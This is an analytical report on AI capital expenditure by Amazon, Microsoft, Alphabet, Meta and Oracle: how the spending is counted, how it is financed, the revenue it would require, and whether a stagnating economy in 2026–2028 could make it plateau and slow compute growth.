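# Whether AI investment will level off in a stagnating economy, and what that would do to the pace of AI progress

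## What is being funded, how it is counted, and what saturation would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training these models and serving them to customers takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and the companies that build data centres for the chips pay for most of the equipment before it earns anything. Spending on such long-lived assets is called capital expenditure, or capex. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the yearly capex of the five biggest American builders at $155 billion in 2022 and, based on forecasts from early 2026, at about $755 billion in 2026. That is nearly a fivefold rise, while US gross domestic product (GDP), in current dollars, grew by about a quarter over the same years.

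Spending cannot outgrow the economy at that rate for long, but nobody knows when it will stop doing so, or whether several years of weak growth would make it stop sooner.

The state of the economy affects when AI reaches a given capability through several steps. The economy produces the profits, savings and tax receipts on which funders draw. Funders put part of this money into AI budgets, which buy compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. More compute and better methods produce more capable models, and the speed of that improvement determines when a model reaches any given level. An economic shock can fade before it affects AI progress, because companies may protect their AI budgets in a recession or researchers may find methods that need less compute. AI spending also affects the economy. Wachter and Wachter estimate that AI investment accounted for about one fifth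 of the 2.2% growth in US real GDP in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, so a cut in AI spending would itself weaken the economy.

### Who pays

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the few very large cloud and internet companies that own most AI data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and, more recently, Oracle. A year ago most of them could still fund this spending from what they earned. The combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). In the latest quarter, only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow.

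Borrowing and share sales fill the gap. Alphabet had free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. Oracle sold $20 billion of stock between June and August (Oracle, 2026). JPMorgan estimates that companies have raised $368 billion worldwide this year by selling investment-grade bonds on the public market to pay for AI capex, according to *Moody's* (2026) in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

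Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models. Google and Meta mostly own their chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies and pay with customers' fees and investors' money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

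Neoclouds are smaller companies, often heavily indebted, that build data centres to rent out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, invested $21.5 billion in 2025 by Wachter and Wachter's count, part of it on credit from its equipment suppliers (chiefly Nvidia, the chip designer). Neoclouds, and increasingly hyperscalers too, borrow from banks, bond investors and private credit funds (which lend outside the public markets).

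Governments also pay for AI infrastructure. The market-research firm IDC (2026) lists them, along with companies and cloud providers, among those now deciding how much to build, but the company totals below don't list public money separately.

Much of what these funders buy is used for things other than frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world total. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, image and video generation, and other uses. If total spending levelled off, the leading developers could therefore still grow for a few years by taking a larger share.

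### Counting each dollar once

Money passes through several of these hands before it becomes a chip, and every company on the way reports it.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on renting compute from the same cloud company. The cloud company has also spent $10 billion on building the data centre that supplies the compute. Roughly two thirds of a data centre's cost goes on chips and other computing equipment (Wachter and Wachter take this breakdown from the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh), so equipment makers book about $7 billion in sales. Adding up the investment, the rent, the capex and the equipment sales gives about $37 billion, even though only one data centre was built, at a cost of $10 billion.

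The remedy is to count the money at only one point in the circuit. Capex is the usual choice, because that is where the money becomes physical equipment and because listed companies publish the figure. It indicates how much hardware is on its way. To judge how long the spending can last, it is better to count the money entering from outside, which is what end customers pay and what lenders and investors who are not also suppliers put in.

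Financing is circular when a supplier funds its own customer, as the cloud company did in the example. The credit-rating agency Moody's raised the matter in a note this summer, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Moodys says unprecedented AI spending threatens credit quality*. Cloud companies have invested billions in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend heavily on those companies' clouds, and some of the order backlogs that the cloud companies publish come from these deals. Buying shares in a developer is not capex, so the arrangement does not in itself inflate capex, but it does make the backlogs weaker evidence of demand. Oracle's backlog is $664 billion, and how well that figure indicates demand depends on how much of it comes from customers who must first raise the money to pay.

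Renting between builders raises a smaller problem, and the answer depends on the contract:

- CoreWeave sells its compute under service contracts. A hyperscaler that rents from it books the payment as a running cost and not as capex, so adding CoreWeave's capex to the hyperscalers' counts nothing twice. Wachter and Wachter treat the neoclouds Crusoe, IREN and Lambda in the same way.
- Applied Digital and Hut 8 lease out whole facilities. If the tenant classes its lease as a finance lease (in effect, a purchase by instalments), the building can appear in the tenant's accounts too, and adding the landlord's capex counts it a second time.
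- Oracle has customers who buy the chips themselves and hand them over for Oracle to run. These chips are missing from Oracle's capex. Wachter and Wachter estimate that at the height of the build-up the equipment in Oracle's data centres is worth 1.3 to 2 times what the reported figure implies.

### The five-firm series

Wachter and Wachter's series covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. It is the most useful basis for what follows because they trace nearly every number to a company filing. The growth column is calculated from their totals.

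| Year | Capex, five firms | Change on previous year | Share of US GDP | Share of US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155bn | – | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2023 | $150bn | −3% | – | – |
| 2024 | $226bn | +51% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | $381bn | +69% | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755bn | +98% | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090bn | +44% | 3.4% | 19.2% |

Only the rows for 2022 to 2025 come from audited accounts. The 2026 row uses what the companies told investors early that year, except for Microsoft, which publishes no annual forecast in its filings. Wachter and Wachter extrapolated Microsoft's figure from its quarterly results. The 2027 row is their own estimate, based on signed contracts and leases; no firm had given formal guidance for that year. The GDP shares for the later years assume that the US economy grows by 3% a year in current dollars. Assuming 5%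 growth would lower the 2027 share only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.2%.

The 98% jump in 2026 is somewhat overstated. The 2025 row uses financial years for Microsoft and Oracle, which end in June and May respectively, while the 2026 row uses the calendar year (to within a month for Oracle). Neither row therefore includes several months of late 2025, when spending was rising fast. If both companies are also put on the calendar year for 2025, using the quarterly figures that Wachter and Wachter quote, that year's total is about $413 billion and growth in 2026 is about 83%.

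The $755 billion can be checked against Fitzgerald's table of company guidance at the end of October, which lists Amazon at $220 billion, Alphabet at $195–205 billion, Meta at $135–145 billion and Microsoft at $170 billion. The four total $720–740 billion, compared with $690 billion for the same firms in the series. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft. This comparison needs two adjustments, which have opposite effects.

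Microsoft reported $45.2 billion of capex in the quarter to September, but Sawalka's *How Will Oracle's Heavy AI Spending Shape the Stock's Cash Flow Trend?* gives only $39.4 billion, because it counts only cash additions to property and equipment. Finance leases probably explain most of the gap. The series uses the narrower measure, on which Microsoft's 2026 total would be nearer $150 billion. Oracle is on pace to exceed the $65 billion that Wachter and Wachter tentatively forecast. It spent $28.5 billion between June and August alone, and $70–80 billion for the year now looks more likely. The five-firm total for 2026 is between roughly $770 billion and $810 billion, or about 2.5% of US GDP, depending on how one treats these two firms. The June forecast was a little low, but the difference doesn't change the overall picture.

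### Why other totals for 2026 are larger or smaller

Published totals for the same year range from about $500 billion to about $1 trillion. In January, Moody's expected six American firms to invest $500 billion in data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Data centers will need $3 trillion through 2030, Moody's says* (2026). Its capex forecast for the six had risen to $785 billion by the summer and more than $800 billion by the beginning of December, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. In mid-October, the market-research firm TrendForce forecast $957 billion for nine companies, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

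| Total for 2026 | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $497bn | IDC | AI infrastructure only, not whole company budgets |
| $720–740bn | Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft; guidance in October |
| $755bn | Wachter and Wachter | The same four and Oracle; forecasts from early 2026 |
| Over $800bn | Key4biz, on Moody's | The same five and CoreWeave |
| $957bn | EconoTimes, on TrendForce | The same five and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu |
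| Approaching $1tn | Epoch AI | All AI capex worldwide, as a yearly rate |

Most of the spread in the estimates comes from which firms they count. The five American companies account for about $800 billion. Wachter and Wachter expect another $95 billion or so from builders outside their list, mainly xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) and CoreWeave. The gap between TrendForce's total and the five-firm figure suggests roughly $150 billion for the four Chinese companies, though TrendForce may define capex differently. Together these amounts come to a little over $1 trillion, close to Epoch AI's figure. Even lists of the same length can differ. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* also covers six firms, but includes SpaceX instead of CoreWeave.

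Estimates of annual spending also depend on the period used. The four largest firms spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, or over $840 billion at an annual rate, but their full-year guidance is $100 billion lower. When spending is rising this fast, annualising the third quarter gives a higher figure than the calendar-year total.

Leases are harder to count. Meta (2026) includes principal payments on finance leases in its capex guidance, while Amazon and Alphabet leave finance leases out of theirs. None of the companies includes leases that have not yet begun, which Moody's put at about $1 trillion for the five hyperscalers in mid-2026. Partners also fund some of the construction. Fitzgerald describes data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. Meta has committed to fund 20% of that and will rent the finished sites from 2028 and 2029, so about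 $33 billion of construction for its use is not in its capex. The lease figures matter most in a downturn, because a company can cancel next year's server order far more easily than a fifteen-year lease.

Company capex also includes spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's total covers warehouses, robots and satellites, and in the third quarter its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion out of $78.7 billion. No company publishes a clean split between AI and other spending. A crude correction is to assume that all $155 billion of capex in 2022 was ordinary business spending, and that such spending has not grown since. That would leave $600 billion of additional spending in the 2026 forecast, or 1.9% of US GDP instead of 2.4%.

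The choice of which economy to compare the spending with makes a bigger difference. The five firms build all over the world, while the GDP in the table is American, and Wachter and Wachter call their ratios approximate for that reason. Epoch AI gives its $1 trillion as both 3% of US GDP and almost 1% of world product. World product is the better measure of whether customers can support the spending, since the customers are everywhere. US GDP is more useful for judging the strain on American credit markets and what a spending cut would do to the American economy.

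A dollar of capex does not buy a fixed amount of compute. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) attributed about $25 billion of a $190 billion capex outlook for Microsoft to higher component prices. IDC data quoted by EconoTimes show that revenue across the whole server market was 52% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before, while the number of servers sold was only 15% higher, so revenue per server rose by about a third. Part of that rise pays for more powerful machines and part reflects higher prices, especially for memory chips, but the published figures do not separate the two. Suppliers also ask for payment in advance. Oracle's spending forecast for its current financial year is $70 billion in Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours* and $90–95 billion in Sawalka's article, and the $20–25 billion difference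 matches what Oracle expects to prepay for components.

For most purposes, using the same source every year matters more than which source it is. A forecaster who takes one year's total from TrendForce and the next from Moody's will see a false plateau, because the two count different lists of companies.

### Slowdown, plateau, contraction and saturation

In a slowdown, spending grows by a smaller percentage than before. In a plateau it stays level, and in a contraction it falls. News reports often confuse the three. Wachter and Wachter's figures include a slowdown, from growth of 83% or more in 2026 to 44% in 2027, but spending still rises by $335 billion in 2027, almost as much as the $374 billion increase in 2026. Microsoft lowered its guidance for 2026 by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, but its spending that year will still be its largest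 ever.

Stagnation means several years of weak real growth, with or without high inflation. A recession is a shorter fall in output. Stagflation is stagnation with high inflation, and it makes capex figures misleading because they are in current dollars. If prices and AI budgets both rise by 6% a year, reported spending sets a record every year while the quantity of equipment bought stays the same.

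Saturation means that AI spending can no longer grow faster than the economy that funds it, so its share of GDP stops rising. If this happened at the 2027 estimate of $1,090 billion, and GDP grew by 3% a year in current dollars, capex would rise by about $33 billion in 2028, a tenth of the previous year's increase. If GDP did not grow, capex would not rise.

Saturation does not need a recession, because a healthy economy also has only so much to spare. And a plateau need not be saturation. Spending may stall for a year or two because power connections are late or lenders lose their nerve, and then pick up again. For dates the difference is large: a stall costs roughly the time it lasts, while saturation lowers the growth rate for as long as the economy itself grows at its usual pace. (Epoch AI allows for one way out, which is that AI speeds up economic growth and so raises its own ceiling.)

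Growth in compute purchases slows well before spending shrinks. The amount of new compute companies buy in a year is their spending divided by the price of a unit of compute. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective per year. At that rate, purchases of new compute grow by a factor of about 2.2 (1.7 × 1.3) if spending grows by 70%, and by a factor of 1.3 if spending is flat.

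The table applies this to Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them during that year. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the common unit. The calculation is illustrative and ignores chips that wear out.

| Growth in spending per year | Growth in new compute per year | World total after two years |
|---|---|---|
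| 70% | 2.2× | about 115 million |
| 35% | 1.8× | about 84 million |
| 0% | 1.3× | about 60 million |

If spending growth halves but spending never falls, the world will have about a quarter less compute after two years than it would have had. If spending stays flat, total compute will still triple, because each year's purchases add to the chips already running, but it would have grown almost sixfold had spending kept growing at its previous rate. The 30% figure is the weakest part of this calculation because it is a historical average. In 2026, the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI, and components became more expensive. If chips stop getting cheaper, compute growth will slow even if spending keeps growing at the same rate.

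## How high AI spending could go before it meets a limit

AI capex in 2026 is about 2.5% of US GDP, and it could in principle start to level off at that share or at one several times higher. Spending is limited by how much labour and equipment the economy can supply, how much cash the companies have, how much lenders will add and, eventually, how much customers will pay. As a group, the largest builders have already spent more than their own cash. The other limits are further off, and how far depends mostly on how much AI will earn.

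### The size of the economy

Capex at the five firms is roughly doubling this year. The table shows how spending would rise as a share of US GDP if it doubled every year or grew at either of two slower rates, while GDP grew by 5% a year in current dollars. The starting point is Wachter and Wachter's figure of 2.4% for 2026. Each year the share is multiplied by spending's growth factor divided by GDP's, so doubling multiplies it by 2 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.9.

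| Growth in AI capex per year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6% | 8.7% | 16.6% | 31.6% |
| 44% | 3.3% | 4.5% | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| 25% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 4.8% |

The 44% is Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027. The research firm Entext expects about 25% for that year, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*.

All private fixed investment in the United States, which includes houses, factories, machinery and software, is roughly 17% of GDP. If AI capex doubled every year, it would be about that large by 2029. Long before then, AI builders would be competing with everyone else for workers, land and savings.

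The problem comes a year or two later if AI spending is measured against world GDP. If its share doubled each year from almost 1% now, it would reach about 7% in 2029 and 13% in 2030.

AI spending cannot keep doubling every year for much longer, but it could still rise far above its current level. At 25% annual growth, AI capex would still be below 5% of US GDP in 2030. A weak economy would hardly change these shares. Even if GDP did not grow at all, yearly doubling would bring AI capex to 19% of GDP in 2029 instead of 16.6%. Stagnation would have to slow AI spending in some other way, such as by reducing profits, making lenders nervous or leaving customers with less to spend.

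### Cash and borrowing

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave generated $644 billion of cash after dividends in the year to June, while their 2026 capex will exceed $800 billion, according to Moody's figures in Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027*. The gap of more than $150 billion is approximate because the two periods overlap by only half a year. Moody's expects the same six companies to spend over $1 trillion in 2027. To pay for that from their own cash, they would have to generate at least 55% more than they did in the year to June.

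S&P Global Ratings expects the six companies on its own list to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. That forecast recovery depends partly on slower capex growth, since S&P generally assumes in its models that revenue will accelerate and capex growth will slow from 2028.

A company that has used up its cash can keep building as long as lenders or shareholders will fund it. At mid-year the five hyperscalers had about $770 billion of adjusted debt, Moody's measure of what a company owes. That is slightly more than the cash they generate in a year after paying dividends. They also had $2.8 trillion of commitments that this measure mostly leaves out, including the $1 trillion of data-centre leases that have not yet begun.

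The leases have grown quickly. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Moody's put them at $662 billion. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to the filings that Wachter and Wachter cite.

Commitments differ from debt because the company gets something in return for each payment, and the payments are spread over many years. But the company has promised to make those payments regardless of its revenue. Debt and commitments together come to about five and a half times the yearly cash figure. Even so, Moody's thinks most of the hyperscalers can carry more debt. It expects more of the risk to move to banks, private credit funds and other investors, and warns that more expensive funding could eventually slow spending, especially at companies with little financial flexibility.

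JPMorgan's strategists expect companies to raise $540–550 billion in debt for AI in 2027, Bloomberg reports. This includes $450 billion from investment-grade bonds, $65 billion from leveraged finance (lending to companies with weaker credit) and $25–35 billion from securitised products (bonds backed by pools of assets). The strategists warn that at this scale, debt markets are approaching their capacity.

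The bank estimates that new data centres will cost $7 trillion between 2027 and 2031 and expects $2.9 trillion of that to be equity, largely from the builders' own cash flow. If debt covers the rest, lenders would have to supply about $820 billion a year, about 50% more than the total for 2027. Some of this could come from private loans that the 2027 figure leaves out.

The collateral is also getting worse. JPMorgan's strategists write that by 2031, financing needs for chips could be four times those for the powered buildings that house them. Chips lose most of their value within a few years, while a building keeps much of its value for decades and gives a lender something to sell after a default.

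JPMorgan expects AI capex to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off in 2028. Its five-year total of $7 trillion fits that forecast, averaging $1.4 trillion a year. The strategists attribute the plateau to the industry settling into a steady rate of spending, and they don't assume a recession. A plateau in 2028 therefore wouldn't by itself show that a weak economy was the cause.

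### The revenue the spending needs

IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026) reports how Gartner, a research firm, compared planned spending with likely revenue in an October analysis. The owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capex, financing costs and a 12% return on the capital invested. Gartner expects them to get $3.6 trillion at most.

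The calculation uses capex of $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030, according to UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion AI investment gap by 2030*. For revenue, Gartner counts only the part of customers' AI spending that reaches data-centre owners. It expects less than half of AI revenue to go to companies that own a lot of infrastructure, because many AI companies own little. If spending continues as planned, Gartner doesn't expect the 12% return before the end of 2032. By then, owners could have to lower the stated value of more than $4 trillion of assets in their accounts.

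A simple formula gives the revenue that any amount of capex requires. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a company buys equipment until the last dollar's worth is expected to earn the required return plus depreciation each year. Depreciation is one divided by the asset's life in years. Equipment also has running costs, such as electricity and staff, so the result has to be divided by the margin, the share of revenue left after those costs:

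*Required revenue per year = capex × (1 ÷ asset life + required return) ÷ margin*

Take $1 trillion of capex, about what the world is spending this year, with a five-year life, Gartner's 12% return and a margin of 60%, which is a guess. The sum is $1,000 billion × (0.20 + 0.12) ÷ 0.60, or $533 billion a year for five years. The assumed life makes a large difference:

| Asset life | Revenue needed per year for each $1 trillion of capex |
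|---|---|
| 3 years | $756bn |
| 4 years | $617bn |
| 5 years | $533bn |
| 6 years | $478bn |

These figures are somewhat high because the formula includes a return on the full purchase price every year, even though the owner recovers part of that price over time. A loan-style calculation with equal yearly payments gives $462 billion for the five-year case.

Nobody knows the useful life of AI chips yet, because it depends more on when newer chips make older ones uneconomic to run than on when they break. Wachter and Wachter assume four years for servers and chips.

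Each year's purchases add to the revenue needed. If companies spent $1 trillion every year and the equipment lasted five years, they would have five years' worth of equipment in service at once, which would have to bring in about $2.7 trillion a year. The same formula comes within about 12% of Gartner's $8.5 trillion when applied to Gartner's spending path, assuming each year's equipment starts to earn a year after purchase. Gartner's requirement is therefore reasonable on ordinary assumptions, and the disagreement is about how much revenue will arrive.

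The consulting firm Bain has a higher estimate. Rai reports in *Global AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion to justify data centres* that Bain estimates the industry will need to earn $6 trillion a year by 2031, when spending on AI infrastructure may reach $1.5 trillion a year. For that much spending, the formula gives $4 trillion with a 60% margin and $6 trillion with a 40% margin.

A year earlier, Bain expected data-centre spending to reach nearly $500 billion a year by 2030 and to require $2 trillion of revenue, according to Singh in *AI demand could push data centre spend to USD 500 billion*. Required revenue is four times yearly spending in both reports, so it tripled because Bain's spending forecast did.

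Bain thinks existing AI services may bring in up to $1.8 trillion of the $6 trillion. The other $4.2 trillion would have to come from products that barely exist, in fields such as robotics and drug discovery. David Crawford, the report's lead author, says sustainable funding would require about one extra percentage point of world economic growth a year. Over five years, that would add about 5%, or $5–6 trillion, to a world economy of somewhat more than $100 trillion. In a stagnating economy, the money would have to come from what customers now spend on other things, including wages.

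Current revenue is far lower. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy*, and ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* cites reports that OpenAI was heading for $50 billion a year. With Anthropic's quarter annualized, the two total about $117 billion a year, against the $533 billion that one year's purchases would require. This comparison overstates the gap, because most of the world's AI compute serves other companies and purposes.

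It also leaves out growth. Asianet Newsable presents Anthropic's third quarter as a slowdown because revenue grew by 45%, after growing by 140% in the second. If those are increases on the previous quarter, a year of growth at 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue. A company of that size probably can't keep this up, but another year or two of such growth would change Gartner's picture considerably.

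Gartner's chief forecaster, John Lovelock, told CNBC that the supply of compute already exceeds demand. That seems inconsistent with chip rental prices, which rose by about 30% this year, and Moody's doesn't expect demand for AI compute to weaken in 2027.

Gartner's case is stronger for neoclouds, which have no other business to support them. It expects spending on rented AI infrastructure to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030. Under the same assumptions as before, $174 billion a year would justify about $325 billion of equipment in total. Gartner predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030.

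### Whether a limit exists apart from returns

If AI did earn enough, it could make sense to invest a very large share of output in it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes an economic model in which money buys compute and research, more compute lets AI do more kinds of work, and the additional output funds further investment. A single planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximize a typical household's consumption over time. Investment in compute can exceed 10% of world GDP, and most of it comes before AI has produced much of value. The planner accepts lower consumption now because automation makes the economy much richer later.

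When Epoch AI published the model in March 2025, 10% of world GDP was about fifty times AI spending. It is now a little over ten times AI spending.

The default settings give an even higher figure, with the planner immediately putting 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and warns against reading the model's output as precise predictions. The result depends on the strong assumptions that AI can eventually do any task if it has enough compute, and that software can replace physical workers without anyone having to build robots.

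*GATE* (2025), the model's technical paper, adds that the planner in the basic version knows the future. Users can add uncertainty about how much work a given amount of compute will automate, which should reduce investment. They can also account for research benefits that go to people other than the investor, which also reduces investment. In every version, though, the planner needs no lenders and cannot go bankrupt. GATE therefore shows that spending above 10% of world GDP could be worthwhile if its assumptions held, but not that banks and shareholders would fund it.

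Wachter and Wachter start from what companies actually spend and ask what they must believe. They assume that a company wants equipment in proportion to how productive it is, so a lasting jump in productivity makes it want that much more equipment. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion a year. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and this spending only replaced the loss, the stock was worth $155 billion ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion.
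2. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion, counting the estimates for the last two years.
3. That is enough to raise the stock to about $1,670 billion in the first year and replace a quarter of it in each of the next three.
4. Dividing $1,670 billion by $620 billion gives 2.7, the number of times more productive the companies must expect AI equipment to be.

Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment must earn a 15% return, but the choice of 15% doesn't affect this result, because the same return applies before and after the jump. For individual companies, the implied jump ranges from 2.0 times at Amazon to 6.1 times at Oracle.

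The calculation assumes that the companies at least break even on the last dollar they invest, so it measures what they expect. If they are wrong about demand, it still gives 2.7, and if they had spent twice as much on the same mistake, it would have given a larger number. Companies have been wrong together before, and Wachter and Wachter cite the laying of fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They also point out that companies racing for the same market may each invest as if they will win most of it, and together build more than the market can support. If managers are overcautious, the calculation gives too low a number.

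After the companies have built what they want, the model allows for up to two more jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030. Wachter and Wachter give each a 50% chance, a figure they chose to represent maximum uncertainty and did not estimate from data.

| Further jumps in productivity | Probability | AI capex per year after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $441bn |
| One | 50% | $1,186bn |
| Two | 25% | $3,192bn |

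With no further jump, capex falls to about 40% of the 2027 estimate, because the companies already have the equipment they wanted and only need to replace what wears out. With one further jump, spending after 2030 is close to its 2027 level. So in this model, spending can level off or fall sharply even if the companies were right about the first jump.

### How earlier forecasts of a ceiling fared

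CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in *AI and Compute* (2022) that growth in the compute used for deep learning (the method behind today's AI models) would soon slow. It reasoned that training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models were hard to spread over many processors. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model from 2012, growth of roughly five times a year. CSET thought this rate almost certainly could not last, and said the slowdown might already have begun. It expected better algorithms and hardware to partly offset the slowdown.

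Three years later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimated that training compute had grown fourfold to fivefold a year since 2010 and projected that a similar pace would continue. The rate may have dipped a little, but the slowdown that CSET expected did not come. CSET was right that training would become very expensive, but it underestimated how much companies and investors would be willing to pay.

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, makes the case for growth to the end of the decade. If current trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, on clusters of chips that cost about $200 billion, or close to 1% of US GDP. A single frontier training run took up only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute, so training runs could grow faster than total installed compute for some time. Revenue at the leading developers was tripling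 each year, and at that rate would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

Epoch AI found no single compelling reason why progress should stop before then, but it named a change in investor sentiment among the most credible causes of a slowdown. Its compute forecast holds only "as long as investment keeps growing". It argues that better models will earn more and so attract more investment, which means the forecast depends on revenue.

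Even forecasters who expected strong growth have guessed too low. Bain forecast $500 billion a year for 2030, but Gartner puts AI infrastructure spending at nearly twice that in 2026. In January, Moody's expected six companies to invest $600 billion in data centres in 2027, according to Capacity (2026). By October it expected nearly $1 trillion of capex from the same companies, according to Reuters' *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*, though part of the difference is that capex covers more than data centres. For spending on AI data centres from 2025 to 2030, McKinsey's central scenario was $5.2 trillion and its high scenario was $7.9 trillion. Gartner's $7.5 trillion for the same years is close to the high scenario.

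These errors are a reason to distrust any exact ceiling, but they don't show that the next forecast will also be too low. When a boom grows faster than expected, forecasts keep turning out too low until the year spending peaks. JPMorgan's forecast of a plateau in 2028 is only one bank's view, but it deserves more weight than CSET's warning did, because it rests on cash shortfalls and debts already in company accounts, whereas CSET had to guess how much funders would tolerate.

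## How a stagnating economy would reach private AI funding

The largest AI builders already spend more than they earn. A weak economy would cut the profits that pay for most of their spending and make it harder to raise the rest from lenders and shareholders. The damage would depend on the kind of weakness, above all on whether interest rates fell or rose.

### The economy at the end of 2026

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, published forecasts on 4 December. The growth figures below come from The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026) and the inflation figures from Dir.bg's *ОИСР* (2026).

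| Forecast, % per year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World growth | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| United States | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Euro area | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Japan | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| China | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| India | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| G20 inflation | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

The world economy is growing unevenly and facing an energy shock, but it is not stagnating overall. Iran has effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz during its war with the United States and Israel, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects oil to average $96 a barrel this year, nearly 41% more than in 2025. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports an IMF calculation that 32 countries now produce 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. The euro area and Japan are close to stagnation, with growth of about 1% a year through 2028. But most companies that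 fund AI are American, and the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, its fastest in a year, according to the first official estimate, cited in Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026).

Two features of stagflation are already present, though. Inflation is well above the 2% that most central banks target, and central banks have raised interest rates in response. The OECD expects major central banks to keep raising rates in the coming months, according to *منظمة التعاون الاقتصادي* (2026) in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

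The IMF's main forecast of 3.4% world growth in 2027 assumes that oil and gas shipments through the strait resume by March and that the boom in AI demand moderates, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The IMF therefore expects some slowdown in AI even without a recession.

### Five channels

Advertising would probably weaken first. Advertisers can cut their online budgets overnight, and Meta, which earns almost all its revenue from adverts, would see the effect within weeks. Alphabet and Amazon would soon follow, Amazon because its shops depend on household spending. Cloud revenue would hold up for longer because large customers sign multi-year contracts. Growth in Alphabet's search revenue slowed from 19% in the March quarter to 12% in the September quarter, and Amazon's online shops grew by only 2%, according to a report by the investment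 bank Jefferies (cited in NDTV Profit, 2026). A weak economy probably didn't cause this, because US consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter.

A small loss of profit now adds a lot to what these companies have to borrow. If the $644 billion of cash at the six companies Moody's follows fell by 10% and their capex stayed at $800 billion, the amount they would have to raise from outside would grow by about 40%, from $156 billion to $220 billion.

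Cuts in customers' technology budgets would reach developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic before cloud companies. Customers who pay by usage can cut back at once, while subscribers usually wait until their contracts are up for renewal, often within a year. Many could do without AI for a while. Fewer than 10% of people use AI for work every day, and most firms that have adopted it have not reorganised their work around it, according to OECD findings in The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026).

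Emburse, which sells expense-management software, has data on what hundreds of its customers spend on AI. Their total spending doubled from $28.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $56.2 million in the third, according to Investimenti Magazine's *AI, investimenti e importazioni* (2026). The median customer spent only $6,243 in the third quarter, so it would save very little by cutting back. But the ten biggest spenders accounted for 58% of the total, so much of the growth would disappear if a few of them cut back.

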